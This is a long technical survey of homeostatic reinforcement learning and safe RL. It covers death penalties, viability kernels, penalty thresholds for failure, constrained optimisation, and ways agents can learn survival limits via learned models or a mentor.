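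A designer can add a penalty C for dying, which has the same effect as freezing the dead agent at D_T + C instead of D_T. A bonus b for every step survived is equivalent to a penalty of b/(1 − γ) for dying, so when γ is 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 is equivalent to a penalty of 1. Either can make death worse than any way of living if it is large enough, but the agent will still accept a small enough chance of death in exchange for less discomfort.

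Another remedy is a drive that rises without limit near the lethal point, such as −25 ln(1 − x²/25) for a deviation x and a lethal deviation of 5. This drive is close to x² near the set point, then rises to about 11 at a deviation of 3 and about 81 at 4.9. No finite gain can make up for reaching 5. But if every policy has some chance of reaching it, every policy has an expected total reward of minus infinity, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them. The remedy also covers only the variables in the drive, so a well-fed agent can still die by walking off a cliff while its drive is near zero.

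### How published agents treat death

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal to find two kinds of food. The animal's level of each nutrient has a set point of 0, and the animal dies, ending the run, if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. The reward is 100 times the decrease in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for tilting and effort, with no separate term for death.

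An animal that stops eating at its set point takes nearly 6,700 steps to starve. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, a loss that far ahead keeps only about a thousandth of its weight. The animal therefore probably learns to eat mostly from the immediate fall in drive after a meal, and very little from the prospect of death.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) shows what can happen when an agent is not penalized for the end of a run. One agent controls the food and at each step either eats or feeds a partner that cannot feed itself. The run ends if either agent stays low on energy for ten steps in a row. If the first agent always eats, its partner starves an average of about 20 steps after its last meal, which ends the run for both.

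Agents rewarded only for their own homeostasis rarely passed food, and their runs did not get longer with training. The frozen-drive calculation suggests why. An agent that has just eaten is in its best possible state when the run ends, so it loses no reward. If it passes the food instead, it has a 10 per cent risk of becoming low on energy itself. The runs became long only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the feeding agent's own.

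### Equal drive in safe and doomed states

With 3 units of charge, the robot can just get home from position 3, but from position 4 it will run out before it arrives. Its drive is 9 at both positions because drive depends only on the battery.

The immediate reward does not reveal the fatal step either. From position 3 with 3 units, a step in either direction leaves the robot with 2 units, raises its drive from 9 to 16 and gives a reward of −7. The difference appears only later:

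| Step from position 3 with 3 units | Reward now | Total reward, γ = 0.9, ignoring the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the charger | −7 | 5.15 |
| Towards the prize | −7 | −24.01 |

A value function can distinguish the two steps if it depends on the robot's position as well as its battery, which homeostatic reinforcement learning allows. With the battery at 3 units, the value is 5.15 at position 3 and −24.01 at position 4, although the drive is the same. The agent can therefore recognize a point of no return, but only through what it has learned or can calculate about its surroundings.

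The value function also has to give enough weight to later rewards. In the table, the whole difference arises on the third step, when one robot recharges and the other fails. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance four needs, using a range of discount factors. A standard agent kept its needs closest to their set points with a discount factor of 0.5. At that value, a difference of 36 in reward 20 steps ahead is worth less than 0.0001 now. A discount factor that works well for everyday regulation can thus give almost no weight to a distant point of no return.

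These values are also hard to learn, because an animal cannot learn about lethal states by visiting them. Keramati and Gutkin claim that their agents learn to avoid extreme deviations without experiencing them, and Hulme, Morville and Gutkin (2019) make the same claim in *Neurocomputational theories of homeostatic control*. The supporting simulation has one internal variable, which the agent moves up or down by one unit at a time. At first the agent moves at random, so a long run in one direction is unlikely. Ten successive steps away from the set point have a probability of about one in a thousand. Each step away also brings a punishment, which makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

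One simulated agent started 30 units from its set point and never strayed more than 40 units from it in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. The simulation had no lethal limit, but a limit at 50 would have killed at least one agent. The agents also had two advantages that the robot at position 3 lacks. They could undo any move with the opposite move, and they were punished immediately for every step towards danger but not for steps towards safety.

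An agent that already has a good model of its surroundings can do better by planning, like the foragers in *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* that stocked up. But the model has to be right about how far apart resources are and how quickly the agent uses them up.

### Several needs and one lethal shortage

When an agent has several needs, the drive function combines them into one number, which can hide a fatal shortage. Suppose an agent has two needs and dies if either deviation reaches 5. If the drive is the plain sum of the deviations, a survivable state with deviations of 3 and 3 has a drive of 6, while a lethal state with deviations of 5 and 0 has a drive of 5. The agent therefore gets more reward for reaching the lethal state.

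Higher exponents give the larger deviation more weight. With m equal to n, the drive changes as follows:

| n | Drive at (3, 3) | Drive at (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Approaching infinity | 3 | 5 |

Any n above about 1.36 ranks these two states correctly. The value of m affects the size of the rewards but not the order of the states. As n grows, the drive approaches the largest single deviation. If each deviation is measured as a fraction of its lethal limit, the largest one reaches 1 exactly when the agent dies, so a drive equal to the largest deviation correctly marks the edge of the constraint set.

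No finite exponent n gives every living state a lower drive than every lethal one. An agent with four needs, all at 90 per cent of their lethal limits, is still alive, but n must be at least 14 for its drive to be lower than that of an agent at the limit for one need and at the set point for the other three. The four-legged animal has the same problem with only two nutrients, because its drive uses squares. It is alive with a squared distance of 1.62 when both levels are at −0.9, but dies with a squared distance of 1 when one level reaches −1 and the other is at 0.

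Using the largest deviation alone avoids this, but it makes learning harder. If an agent is 3 units short of both food and water, eating one unit leaves the largest deviation at 3 and brings no reward. The agent receives a reward only after it also drinks, so it gets no immediate sign that eating helped.

Dulberg and colleagues compared two versions of an agent that moved around a grid with four resources. The agent's four internal variables began at 0.5 and had set points of 5. One version had a single learner with a combined drive. The other had a separate learner for each need, each with its own reward, and chose the action with the highest total value across the four learners. Both versions had about the same number of trainable parameters.

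The separate learners stabilized the agent's needs sooner, and they did well with almost no random exploration added by the designers. When one learner directed the agent towards its own resource, the others learned about places they would not have chosen to visit. Halfway through the 30,000 steps, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one variable at 20, a level the agents had never encountered. This disrupted the single learner's control of the other three needs, and that control did not clearly recover, while the separate learners kept those needs stable. The group's later study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that separate learners also coped better with changing environments and growing numbers of needs.

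Nothing in the 2022 experiment could kill the agent, so these results concern regulation rather than survival. Adding the learners' values may even give less protection against a single severe shortage than using the combined drive. Each learner's drive was its squared deviation, whereas the combined drive was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. Three needs at a deviation of 3 give a total of 27 when squared and added, more than the 25 for one need at 5. Under the combined drive, the three needs give only about 15.6, while the single need still gives 25.

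Separate learners can also miss a conflict between needs. Suppose food is three steps to the left, water is three steps to the right, and the agent will die unless it gets both within four steps. It can reach either one in time, but not both, so it will die. This design is based on standard Q-learning, in which each learner values a state as if its own preferred actions will follow. The food learner therefore treats the food as reachable, the water learner treats the water as reachable, and adding their values does not reveal that the agent cannot reach both in time.

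### Rewards for things that do not meet a need

Even a well-chosen drive function fails if the agent misjudges what it consumes, as it may with calorie-free saccharin. For example, an agent with a squared drive might be 3 units short of food and estimate that each mouthful supplies one unit. Successive mouthfuls of real food give rewards of 5, 3 and 1, a discounted total of about 8.5 with γ at 0.9. Saccharin gives a reward of 5 every time, because the agent's actual shortage never shrinks, and the discounted total is 50 if the agent eats it forever. If the agent grows hungrier as it eats, each mouthful gives a larger reward than the last.

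Saccharin rewards the agent without meeting its need at all. Real food stops being rewarding once the shortage ends, but saccharin stays rewarding because the agent is still starving.

An agent can learn from the later effects of what it eats, but it has to do so before it runs out of energy. If each mouthful of saccharin corrects the estimate by a tenth of the remaining error, the estimate is still almost half a unit after seven mouthfuls. The agent's survival depends on how much energy it started with and how soon it switches to something else.

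Overeating involves a different error. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a fixed bonus for very tasty food made agents settle above their set point even when normal food was also available. Keramati and Gutkin note that the bonus can also be read as an error in sensing the body, since the agent behaves as if it were hungrier than it is.

A bonus T shifts the agent's effective set point by T/(2K), where K is the energy in each portion, so smaller portions make the bonus more dangerous. A bonus of 2 on portions of 0.2 units shifts the set point by 5 units. If an excess of 5 units is lethal, this puts the effective set point at the lethal limit. A drive that rises without limit would stop the agent short of that point if the agent senses its internal state correctly.

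### Drive as a measure of the risk of death

The best defence of the theory is to derive the drive function from the risk of death instead of choosing its shape freely. Hulme, Morville and Gutkin argued, according to the review by Yoshida and colleagues, that the function's properties are compatible with curves showing how an animal's chance of survival depends on its condition.

Let p(H) be the chance of surviving the next step in internal state H, and define the drive as

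D(H) = −ln p(H)

The chance of surviving a whole series of steps is the product of the chances at each step. The sum of the drives is therefore minus the logarithm of the chance of surviving them all, and the path with the smallest sum is the safest. (In the free-energy account, p(H) is how often an organism is found in a state, which is not the same thing, because a state can be rare without being deadly.)

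Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, built an agent on this principle. Its reward at each step is ln p, where p is its chance of surviving the step. This chance is highest at a battery level of 60 and falls along a bell curve on both sides, to about 90 per cent at 50 or 70 and 20 per cent at 20. The negative logarithm of this curve is (E − 60)²/1000, where E is the battery level. This is a squared deviation from a set point of 60, the same shape that Keramati and Gutkin use for a single need.

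The agent lived on a grid of nine squares with one food object and one poisonous object, and had to learn which was which. Its battery lost 1 at every step. Food added 5 to the battery, and poison halved the agent's chance of survival. Agents that acted at random typically died within 25 steps. The trained agent lived longer, kept its battery near 60 and learned to avoid the poison. Yoshida (2018) later extended the approach to environments where agents had to rely on visual input.

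Deriving the drive in this way partly solves the problem of combining several needs. If the risks from hunger and thirst are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply, so the drives add. A plain sum is then correct, provided that each drive becomes infinite at its lethal limit. The sums of 6 and 5 were a problem because they counted each deviation only in proportion to its size, even at the point of death.

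But Keramati and Gutkin's usual drive does not fit independent risks. With n = 4 and m = 2, a shortage of 3 units of food gives a drive of 9, and a shortage of 4 units of water gives a drive of 16. These add up to 25, but the formula gives only about 18.4 for both shortages together. If the drive is read as a survival curve, having both shortages is less dangerous than two independent risks would be, although one might expect hunger and thirst to weaken an animal more when they occur together. The same feature makes thirst reduce the reward for eating, so the theory's account of competing needs conflicts with its defence in terms of survival.

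Discounting causes another conflict, because the sum of drives gives the chance of survival only if every step has equal weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a 15 per cent risk of death five steps from now counts for less than a 10 per cent risk now, so the agent would choose the larger risk. But without discounting, the total fall in drive no longer depends on the path, so the agent has no reason to avoid dangerous states along the way.

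Yoshida's reward avoids this second problem because it is the negative of the drive itself, but it maximizes the average logarithm of the chance of survival, which can favour a less safe choice when outcomes are uncertain. For example, one option might give a 50 per cent chance of survival, while another leads with equal probability to a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance. The second option gives a better overall chance, 54.5 per cent, but the reward favours the first because its average logarithm is higher, at −0.69 against −1.16.

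If the reward stops at death, as it would in Yoshida's experiment, where each run ended when the agent died, how strongly it favours safer agents depends on discounting. Without discounting, the expected total is −1.005 for an agent with a 1 per cent risk of death per step and −1.0005 for one with a 0.1 per cent risk. The reward hardly distinguishes between them because the safer agent loses about a tenth as much reward per step but lives ten times as long. At Yoshida's discount factor of 0.95, the totals are about −0.17 and −0.02, so the safer agent is clearly ahead again.

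A survival curve for the next step does not identify doomed states either. The robot with 3 units of charge is certain to survive its next step from both position 3 and position 4. To distinguish these states, a curve would have to give the chance of long-term survival from each combination of position and charge, which is what stochastic viability theory is meant to calculate.

Selection can leave animals with rewards that serve them badly, even though evolution might be expected to give them a drive that matches their risk of death. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated a population in which energy determined births and deaths. Starting from random rewards, the agents evolved positive rewards for food. Their rewards for movement split into two groups, one slightly negative and the other strongly positive. Positive rewards for movement can make agents too active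 to forage efficiently. When some foods were poor or poisonous, the rewards for less important foods were unstable.

Nobody can yet compare the two directly in living animals because, according to Duriez and colleagues, how to observe the drive function is still an open problem. Hulme and colleagues propose survival constraints as one way around some of the theory's difficulties. This would add to homeostatic reward the kind of limit that viability theory starts with.

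## When a penalty for failure can replace a survival constraint

A homeostatic agent needs an extra penalty for dying, but greater comfort or a prize can outweigh that penalty if it is too small. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) combined the viability kernel with the value function of reinforcement learning to work out how large the penalty has to be. Under certain conditions, a finite penalty makes an agent behave exactly as it would under a hard survival constraint.

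### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a designer subtracts a penalty p from the agent's reward when the agent enters the failure set. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite threshold p*. If p > p*, an agent that starts in the kernel and maximizes its total discounted reward stays in the kernel and collects as much reward as any safe policy can.

The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes a time limit T_f within which every doomed state ends in failure, whatever the agent does.

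At best, an agent in a doomed state receives the largest available reward at every step until it fails, then incurs the penalty. Because failure comes within T_f steps, discounting leaves at least a fraction γ^(T_f) of the penalty, so raising the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state without limit. The value of staying in the kernel doesn't depend on the penalty, because a safe agent never incurs it. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying, and raising it further doesn't change which safe policy is best.

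Without the time limit, an agent might delay failure until discounting made the penalty negligible. A deterministic system with finitely many states always has such a limit. An agent that survived for more steps than there are states would visit some state twice. It could repeat the loop between those visits forever, so it was never doomed.

In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + g/γ − V_min] / γ^(T_f)

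- R is the largest reward per step in a doomed state, so the first term is the most an agent could collect by the time it fails.
- g is a one-step reward gap, the largest reward for any action that doesn't lead into the kernel minus the smallest reward for one that does.
- V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe policy.
- The division by γ^(T_f) makes up for the discounting of the penalty.

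With γ = 0.9, R = 1, g = 1 and V_min = 0, suppose every doomed state fails within 10 steps. The bracket is then about 7.97 and γ^(T_f) is about 0.349, so a penalty of about 23 is enough. If failure can take up to 50 steps, the bracket rises only to about 11.1, but γ^(T_f) falls to about 0.005, so the sufficient penalty rises to about 2,150.

A penalty smaller than the formula gives may also work. For the robot on the line, with γ at 0.9 and a prize of 10, a penalty of about 3.7 is enough from every state in the kernel. The formula gives about 99, after adjusting for when the penalty is applied, because it covers the case where the robot collects a prize at every step until it fails.

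The theorem provides a penalty for any known limit on rewards. If rewards later exceed that limit, the penalty may no longer be enough.

### Short-sighted agents and slow disasters

The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, and it grows fastest for agents that discount heavily. With the same rewards as before, the formula gives these sufficient penalties:

| Discount factor | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
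|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,100 | 4.5 quadrillion |
| 0.9 | 23 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 13 | 68 |

The formula would be of no practical use for an agent with a discount factor of 0.5, like the standard agent in Dulberg and colleagues' experiment, if a mistake took 50 steps to kill it.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a similar threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, but their agent is penalized at every step after failure instead of once. At a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold for the total penalty is about 19 for failures within 10 steps and 1,930 for failures within 50. They were considering problems such as braking a car, where the stopping time limits how far ahead the driver must look.

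One remedy is to impose the penalty earlier, when the agent enters a doomed state. T_f would then be 0, and a penalty of about 2.1 would be enough at γ = 0.9. But the designer would have to know which states are doomed, and much of the appeal of a penalty is that it requires only a list of failures.

A longer planning horizon doesn't always reduce the threshold. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the near end. If the fall takes 1 unit of time and crossing the shelf takes 5, a robot with a planning horizon of 0.2 needs a penalty of about 59 to make crossing the better choice, and one with a horizon of 2 needs about 4.3. With a horizon of 10, the penalty needed rises to about 5.4, because a longer horizon also gives more weight to the losses during the crossing.

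### How other rewards change the threshold

Massiani and colleagues also computed penalties for a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used a discount factor of 0.6. When the satellite earned a reward only for being at rest at the right height, any penalty above zero was enough.

The results were different for rewards meant to guide the satellite towards that state. A reward of 1 for being near the right height, at any speed, required a penalty of 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still receive the reward. Subtracting 1 for moving fast, and a further amount for using the thruster, required a penalty of 136. With a smaller penalty, some viable states scored worse than doomed ones.

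When the penalty is the only reward, the value function identifies the kernel directly, because viable states have a value of 0 and doomed states have a negative value. But with a penalty of 1, some of the satellite's doomed states had values as close to zero as −0.0054, so an error slightly larger than that in a learned estimate could make them look safe.

### When some risk is allowed

A survival constraint is a special case of a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some cost within a threshold. In a driving simulation used in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), each collision adds a cost of 1 and the threshold is 1. A limit on the expected total is weaker than a requirement to be safe at every step, as *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov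 and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out.

A common way to solve these problems is to multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that, for a fixed weight, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty. For survival, the cost is failure and the threshold is zero. The best policy then maximizes reward using only actions that keep the agent in the kernel, and a large enough penalty can reproduce this policy.

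A penalty can fail to replace a survival constraint when the constraint's risk threshold is above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two states, a discount factor of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.01 on discounted risk. In the first state, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or take a fatal action, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to the second. Failure comes one step after the fatal action, so discounting reduces its weight to 0.1, and the agent may take the fatal action with a probability of 0.1. This is also its best policy, because the fatal action gives a higher reward than staying.

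If a penalty p replaces the limit, the fatal action is worth 1 − 0.1p and staying is worth 0. The agent always takes the fatal action when p is below 10 and never takes it when p is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted policy to certain death.

Discounting can also understate the risk when the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. The calculation counts only the agent's first choice, but an agent that stays could face that choice at every step. It could take the fatal action with probability 1/11 each time and still have a discounted risk of 0.01, although it would be certain to fail eventually.

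In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give another example in which no weighted sum of rewards produces the best policy. They solve this by including the weights in the agent's state and adjusting them as it acts. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost incurred so far to the state, which makes finite penalty thresholds possible even when some risk is allowed.

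### When outcomes are random

The theorem also assumes that nothing happens by chance. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to uncertain outcomes if the guaranteed kernel replaces the ordinary one. For the robot that sometimes slips, that kernel contains only the charger, and keeping the robot there could require a very large penalty. Suppose there is a prize of 1 at position 1, and a trip there has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure. Ignoring discounting, the penalty would have to be about 100,000. If slips were ten times rarer, the penalty would have to be about 10 billion.

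Thomas and colleagues outline a version that tolerates some risk, but it needs a clear gap between the risks of safe and dangerous actions. Suppose an action with less than a 1 per cent risk of failure counts as safe. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a horizon of 10 steps, their formula works if every dangerous action has more than about a 1.1 per cent chance of causing failure within those steps. With γ at 0.9 and a horizon of 50, the required chance would be 194 per cent, which is impossible, so the formula can't provide a penalty.

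In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for a penalty that makes the best policy minimize the chance of failure, whatever the other rewards are. For tasks that always end, they set the penalty to the range of rewards times D/C, where D is the longest expected time to the end and C measures the smallest difference in risk between any two policies. If rewards vary by 1, D is 10 steps and C is one percentage point, the penalty is 1,000. They claim that no smaller penalty would work, but a smaller one sometimes does in their four-state example.

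### Why very large penalties harm learning

The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty, but it describes the best policy, which an agent that learns by trial and error may never find.

Mani and colleagues trained agents to cross a small simulated island without stepping into the water. Stepping in ended the run with a penalty. Early failures led the agents to assign low values to nearly all states, including safe ones. They ended up moving back and forth near the start, which avoided the water but rarely got them to the goal. Agents that were also told their distance from the water explored more and learned to reach the goal.

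*Trajectory First* (2025) reports a similar result in a task where robots had to press a button. With a much larger penalty for collisions, robots trained with an existing method learned to avoid touching anything, including the button.

Even a small penalty can have this effect. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents to find an invisible path across a grid. Five types of neural network with memory succeeded 14 to 20 per cent of the time. After the researchers added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, all five had a success rate of zero, although the best policy did not change. A bonus for visiting new places raised the rate to almost 60 per cent for the best networks.

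Large penalties can also make learning less stable because, according to *CSPO* (2026), they can increase the random variation in the algorithm's policy updates. A designer therefore wants the smallest penalty that can replace the constraint, but calculating it requires knowing the kernel and the time to failure. *Position* (2025) argues that designers should write non-negotiable requirements as constraints, but acknowledges that fixed penalties are easier to use and often work well enough.

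### Keeping several safe actions available

Many training methods use entropy regularization, which rewards an agent for varying its actions, partly to encourage exploration. At each step, the agent gets a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice, where α is a setting called the temperature. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is, from 0 if the agent is certain to take one action to ln n if it picks among n actions with equal probability.

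*Viability of Future Actions*, a 2025 follow-up to *Safe Value Functions*, combines this bonus with a penalty for failure. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value, including future bonuses and penalties. This probability is never zero, even for a fatal action, so no finite penalty reproduces the hard constraint exactly.

The paper proves that a large enough finite penalty can reduce the probability of each fatal action below any chosen level above zero. A large enough penalty also brings the policy as close as the designer likes to the best policy under the hard constraint. If an agent has one safe and one fatal action, reducing the odds of the fatal one to one in a million takes a difference in value of about 13.8 when α is 1 and about 138 when α is 10.

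The designer can remove the remaining risk by making the trained agent always take its most probable action. The paper proves that this policy is completely safe if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold.

The entropy bonus also favours some safe states over others, which the kernel alone does not do. Under a hard constraint, an agent can choose only among actions that keep it in the kernel. On a grid with four possible moves, the entropy of its choice can reach ln 4 (about 1.39) where all four moves are safe. Next to a cliff, only three moves are safe and the limit is ln 3 (about 1.10), so the bonus gives the agent a reason to stay away from the edge.

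The researchers tested whether this makes agents better able to withstand disturbances. They trained a simulated pendulum and one-legged hopping robot without disturbances, using 25 training runs for each temperature. They rewarded the pendulum for leaning further than its motor could hold it. To test each agent, they had it take its most probable action and added a random disturbance to that action. The table shows the average share of trials in which the agent avoided failure. The maximum disturbance is given as a share of the strongest action available.

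| Temperature α | Pendulum, 50% | Pendulum, 100% | Hopper, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 83% |

Higher temperatures generally improved resistance to disturbances, though the hopper's results varied widely between training runs. The theorems don't cover this resistance, so the only evidence for it comes from the experiments.

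The added safety reduced performance. At higher temperatures, the pendulum stayed more upright and so earned less reward, while the hopper moved more slowly and in some runs learned to stand still. The penalty also has to increase with the temperature. In the paper's grid experiments, an agent that fell off the cliff could still collect the bonus for varied actions, so at a high enough temperature the bonus outweighed any fixed penalty.

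## Learning the limits of survival without fatal mistakes

An agent can learn what to avoid from a penalty for failure only if it can keep learning afterward, which permanent failure prevents. An agent that knew the viability kernel in advance would not need the penalty, but to know the kernel it would have to know how the world responds to each action.

An agent in an unfamiliar world therefore needs a way to find out which actions are fatal without trying them. It might get a warning before the danger becomes fatal, practise in a model built from earlier data, ask somebody who knows, or refuse to act in unfamiliar situations.

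### Stepping back from the brink

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the warning was an immediate punishment for each step away from the set point. They suggest that such punishments could turn an animal back before it reaches a point of no return, such as a body temperature above 45°C.

All 100,000 simulated agents started 30 units from the set point and stayed within 61 units of it for 1,500 trials. An agent that moved at random throughout would have had roughly a 40 per cent chance of going beyond 61 units in that time, so learning from the punishments must be the main reason none of the simulated agents did.

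The agents also stayed within bounds when their discount factor was 0. Such an agent considers only the next reward, so immediate punishments were enough to protect it. Such punishments would not protect the robot at position 3 with 3 units of charge, because the safe move there brings the same punishment as the fatal ones.

They also don't help when a single action can kill. In the simulation, every step was small and reversible. Suppose instead that an animal finds ten unfamiliar plants, nine of them harmless and one deadly. It receives no mild punishments that would warn it away from the deadly one. If it tries the plants in random order, it has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the first five.

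### Counting the safe actions that remain

In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) looked for a warning sign that would also reveal points of no return. Their measure is the number of actions in a state that keep the agent inside the viability kernel, or the size of the range of such actions if actions vary continuously. For the robot, it is 3 at position 1 with 5 units of charge, where every move is safe, and 1 at position 3 with 3 units. It is 0 in every doomed state.

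The agent learns the measure by trial and error. After each action it records a 0 if it failed, and otherwise records its current estimate for the state it has reached. Once it has found that every action in some state fails, it also gives a 0 to any action that leads to that state, and so on backwards. This is the deletion algorithm carried out through experience. The proof that this method finds every doomed state assumes that the agent tries every action in every state again and again. The robot has 22 moves that lead immediately to failure, all made with 1 unit of charge left. To learn the measure exactly, without guessing from similar states, it would have to break down at least 22 times.

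Heim and colleagues reduced the number of failures by letting the agent generalize. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity at untried points from its values nearby and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. Among the actions that are probably safe, the agent takes the one with the most uncertain estimate. They tested this on a simulated spaceship hovering above the ground and on a simple simulated runner. The agent failed in 8 per cent of trials, or about 20 of 250 with the spaceship and 40 of 500 with the runner. After each failure, it restarted in a state that it estimated to be safe. Heim and colleagues recommend the method for failures that are "costly but not critical".

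At most edges of the runner's safe region, the range of safe actions shrank gradually, and the agent could locate the edge with few failures or none. At one edge the range ended abruptly, and the agent had to fail more often to find it.

### Practising inside a learned model

An agent can fail in a model of the world as often as it likes. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use such practice to train a safety filter. (Dyna is an older design in which an agent learns a model from experience and then practises in it.) Because a learned model is unreliable where it has little data, the filter has to keep the agent away from uncertain regions as well as from failure. The method repeats four steps:

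1. Seven neural networks learn from the available data to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, the model counts as uncertain.
2. The filter trains entirely inside the model. It earns 1 for each step in the region that is both safe and certain, and −100 for leaving it.
3. The agent learns its task in the model and in the real environment. Whenever it proposes an action that the filter forbids, the filter substitutes the closest permitted one.
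4. The networks retrain on the agent's new experience. As the certain region grows, the filter becomes less restrictive.

Much of the filter's training starts shortly before a simulated failure, when a different action might still prevent it. An agent in the real world could hardly train in such situations safely.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to reach a goal near the end of its track while keeping a hinged pole within about 24 degrees of vertical. In the other, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables had to move forward without falling or rising above a height limit. Once the walker jumps too hard, nothing it does in the air can keep it below the limit.

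They compared the method with three others. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for failure during training, DH-RL learns a safety filter by interacting with a simulator, and Infoprop-Dyna learns a model but has no protection against failure. Over ten runs of each task, the new method had at most a hundredth as many failures as any of them, and it never failed more than once in a run of the cart task. It performed better than PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL on the cart task and matched PPO-Lagrangian on the walker, but Infoprop-Dyna outscored it on both tasks.

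These failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. The researchers collected these data without safety constraints, using controllers that could already balance, but adding noise to their actions and replacing every second action with a random one. The other methods received the same amount of experience before the count began, so the comparison is fair, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent can start without any data and fail only once. Eisele and colleagues reply that safety without prior knowledge is ill-defined, and that the data could come from the records of any other controller. Records of cautious operation would work, but the filter would at first confine the agent to situations much like those in the records.

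The filter also depends on the model's accuracy. In a check on the cart, every prediction tested in the certain region had an error below 0.01, but the region left out many states that the model predicted well. The certain region was harder to expand with the walker. The filter's discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an average horizon of 100 steps, so the filter may also give too little weight to failures that take much longer to arrive.

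### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn what is fatal from somebody who already knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent faces a new situation at each step and can either act or ask a mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff μ for a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, provided that none has happened before. The agent never observes this payoff, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

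The objective is the product of the payoffs,

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

because this is the probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. A sum could hide a fatal mistake. Suppose an agent is perfectly safe on 9,999 steps and certain to die on one. Its payoffs add up to 9,999 out of a possible 10,000, but their product is 0. Most learning theory uses sums and asks only that the average shortfall per step should approach zero, a standard that this agent comes close to meeting. Plaut and colleagues compare the mentor's chance of surviving the whole period with the agent's, and require the difference to approach zero for longer and longer periods.

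A catastrophe here is any mistake that nobody can repair. For the robot, the step from position 3 to position 4 would have to count as a catastrophe, and the mentor would have to know that this step is fatal.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

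|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L limits how sharply the risk can change. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a spot of 3.1 mm.

The paper proves that even with this assumption, asking only occasionally is not enough in general. If the share of steps on which an agent asks shrinks to zero over longer periods, there are worlds in which the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe and the mentor always avoids one. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many sections. There are two actions, and which one is safe varies unpredictably from section to section, so an answer in one section doesn't help in another.

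Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. But the agent has to guess on about 90 per cent of the steps and gets half of those guesses wrong, so its chance of surviving all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

### When the agent can learn the mentor's policy

The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A driver who always brakes when an obstacle is closer than a certain distance follows a rule with one unknown number, whereas the mentor in the proof has a separate unknown for every section. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are sufficiently spread out. Both dimensions measure how hard a class is to learn.)

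The paper's algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen steps it queries the mentor and lowers the weight of any policy that would have acted differently. On other steps it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights. It takes that policy's action only if the mentor took the same action in a similar earlier situation, and otherwise queries the mentor. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much harm each one can do.

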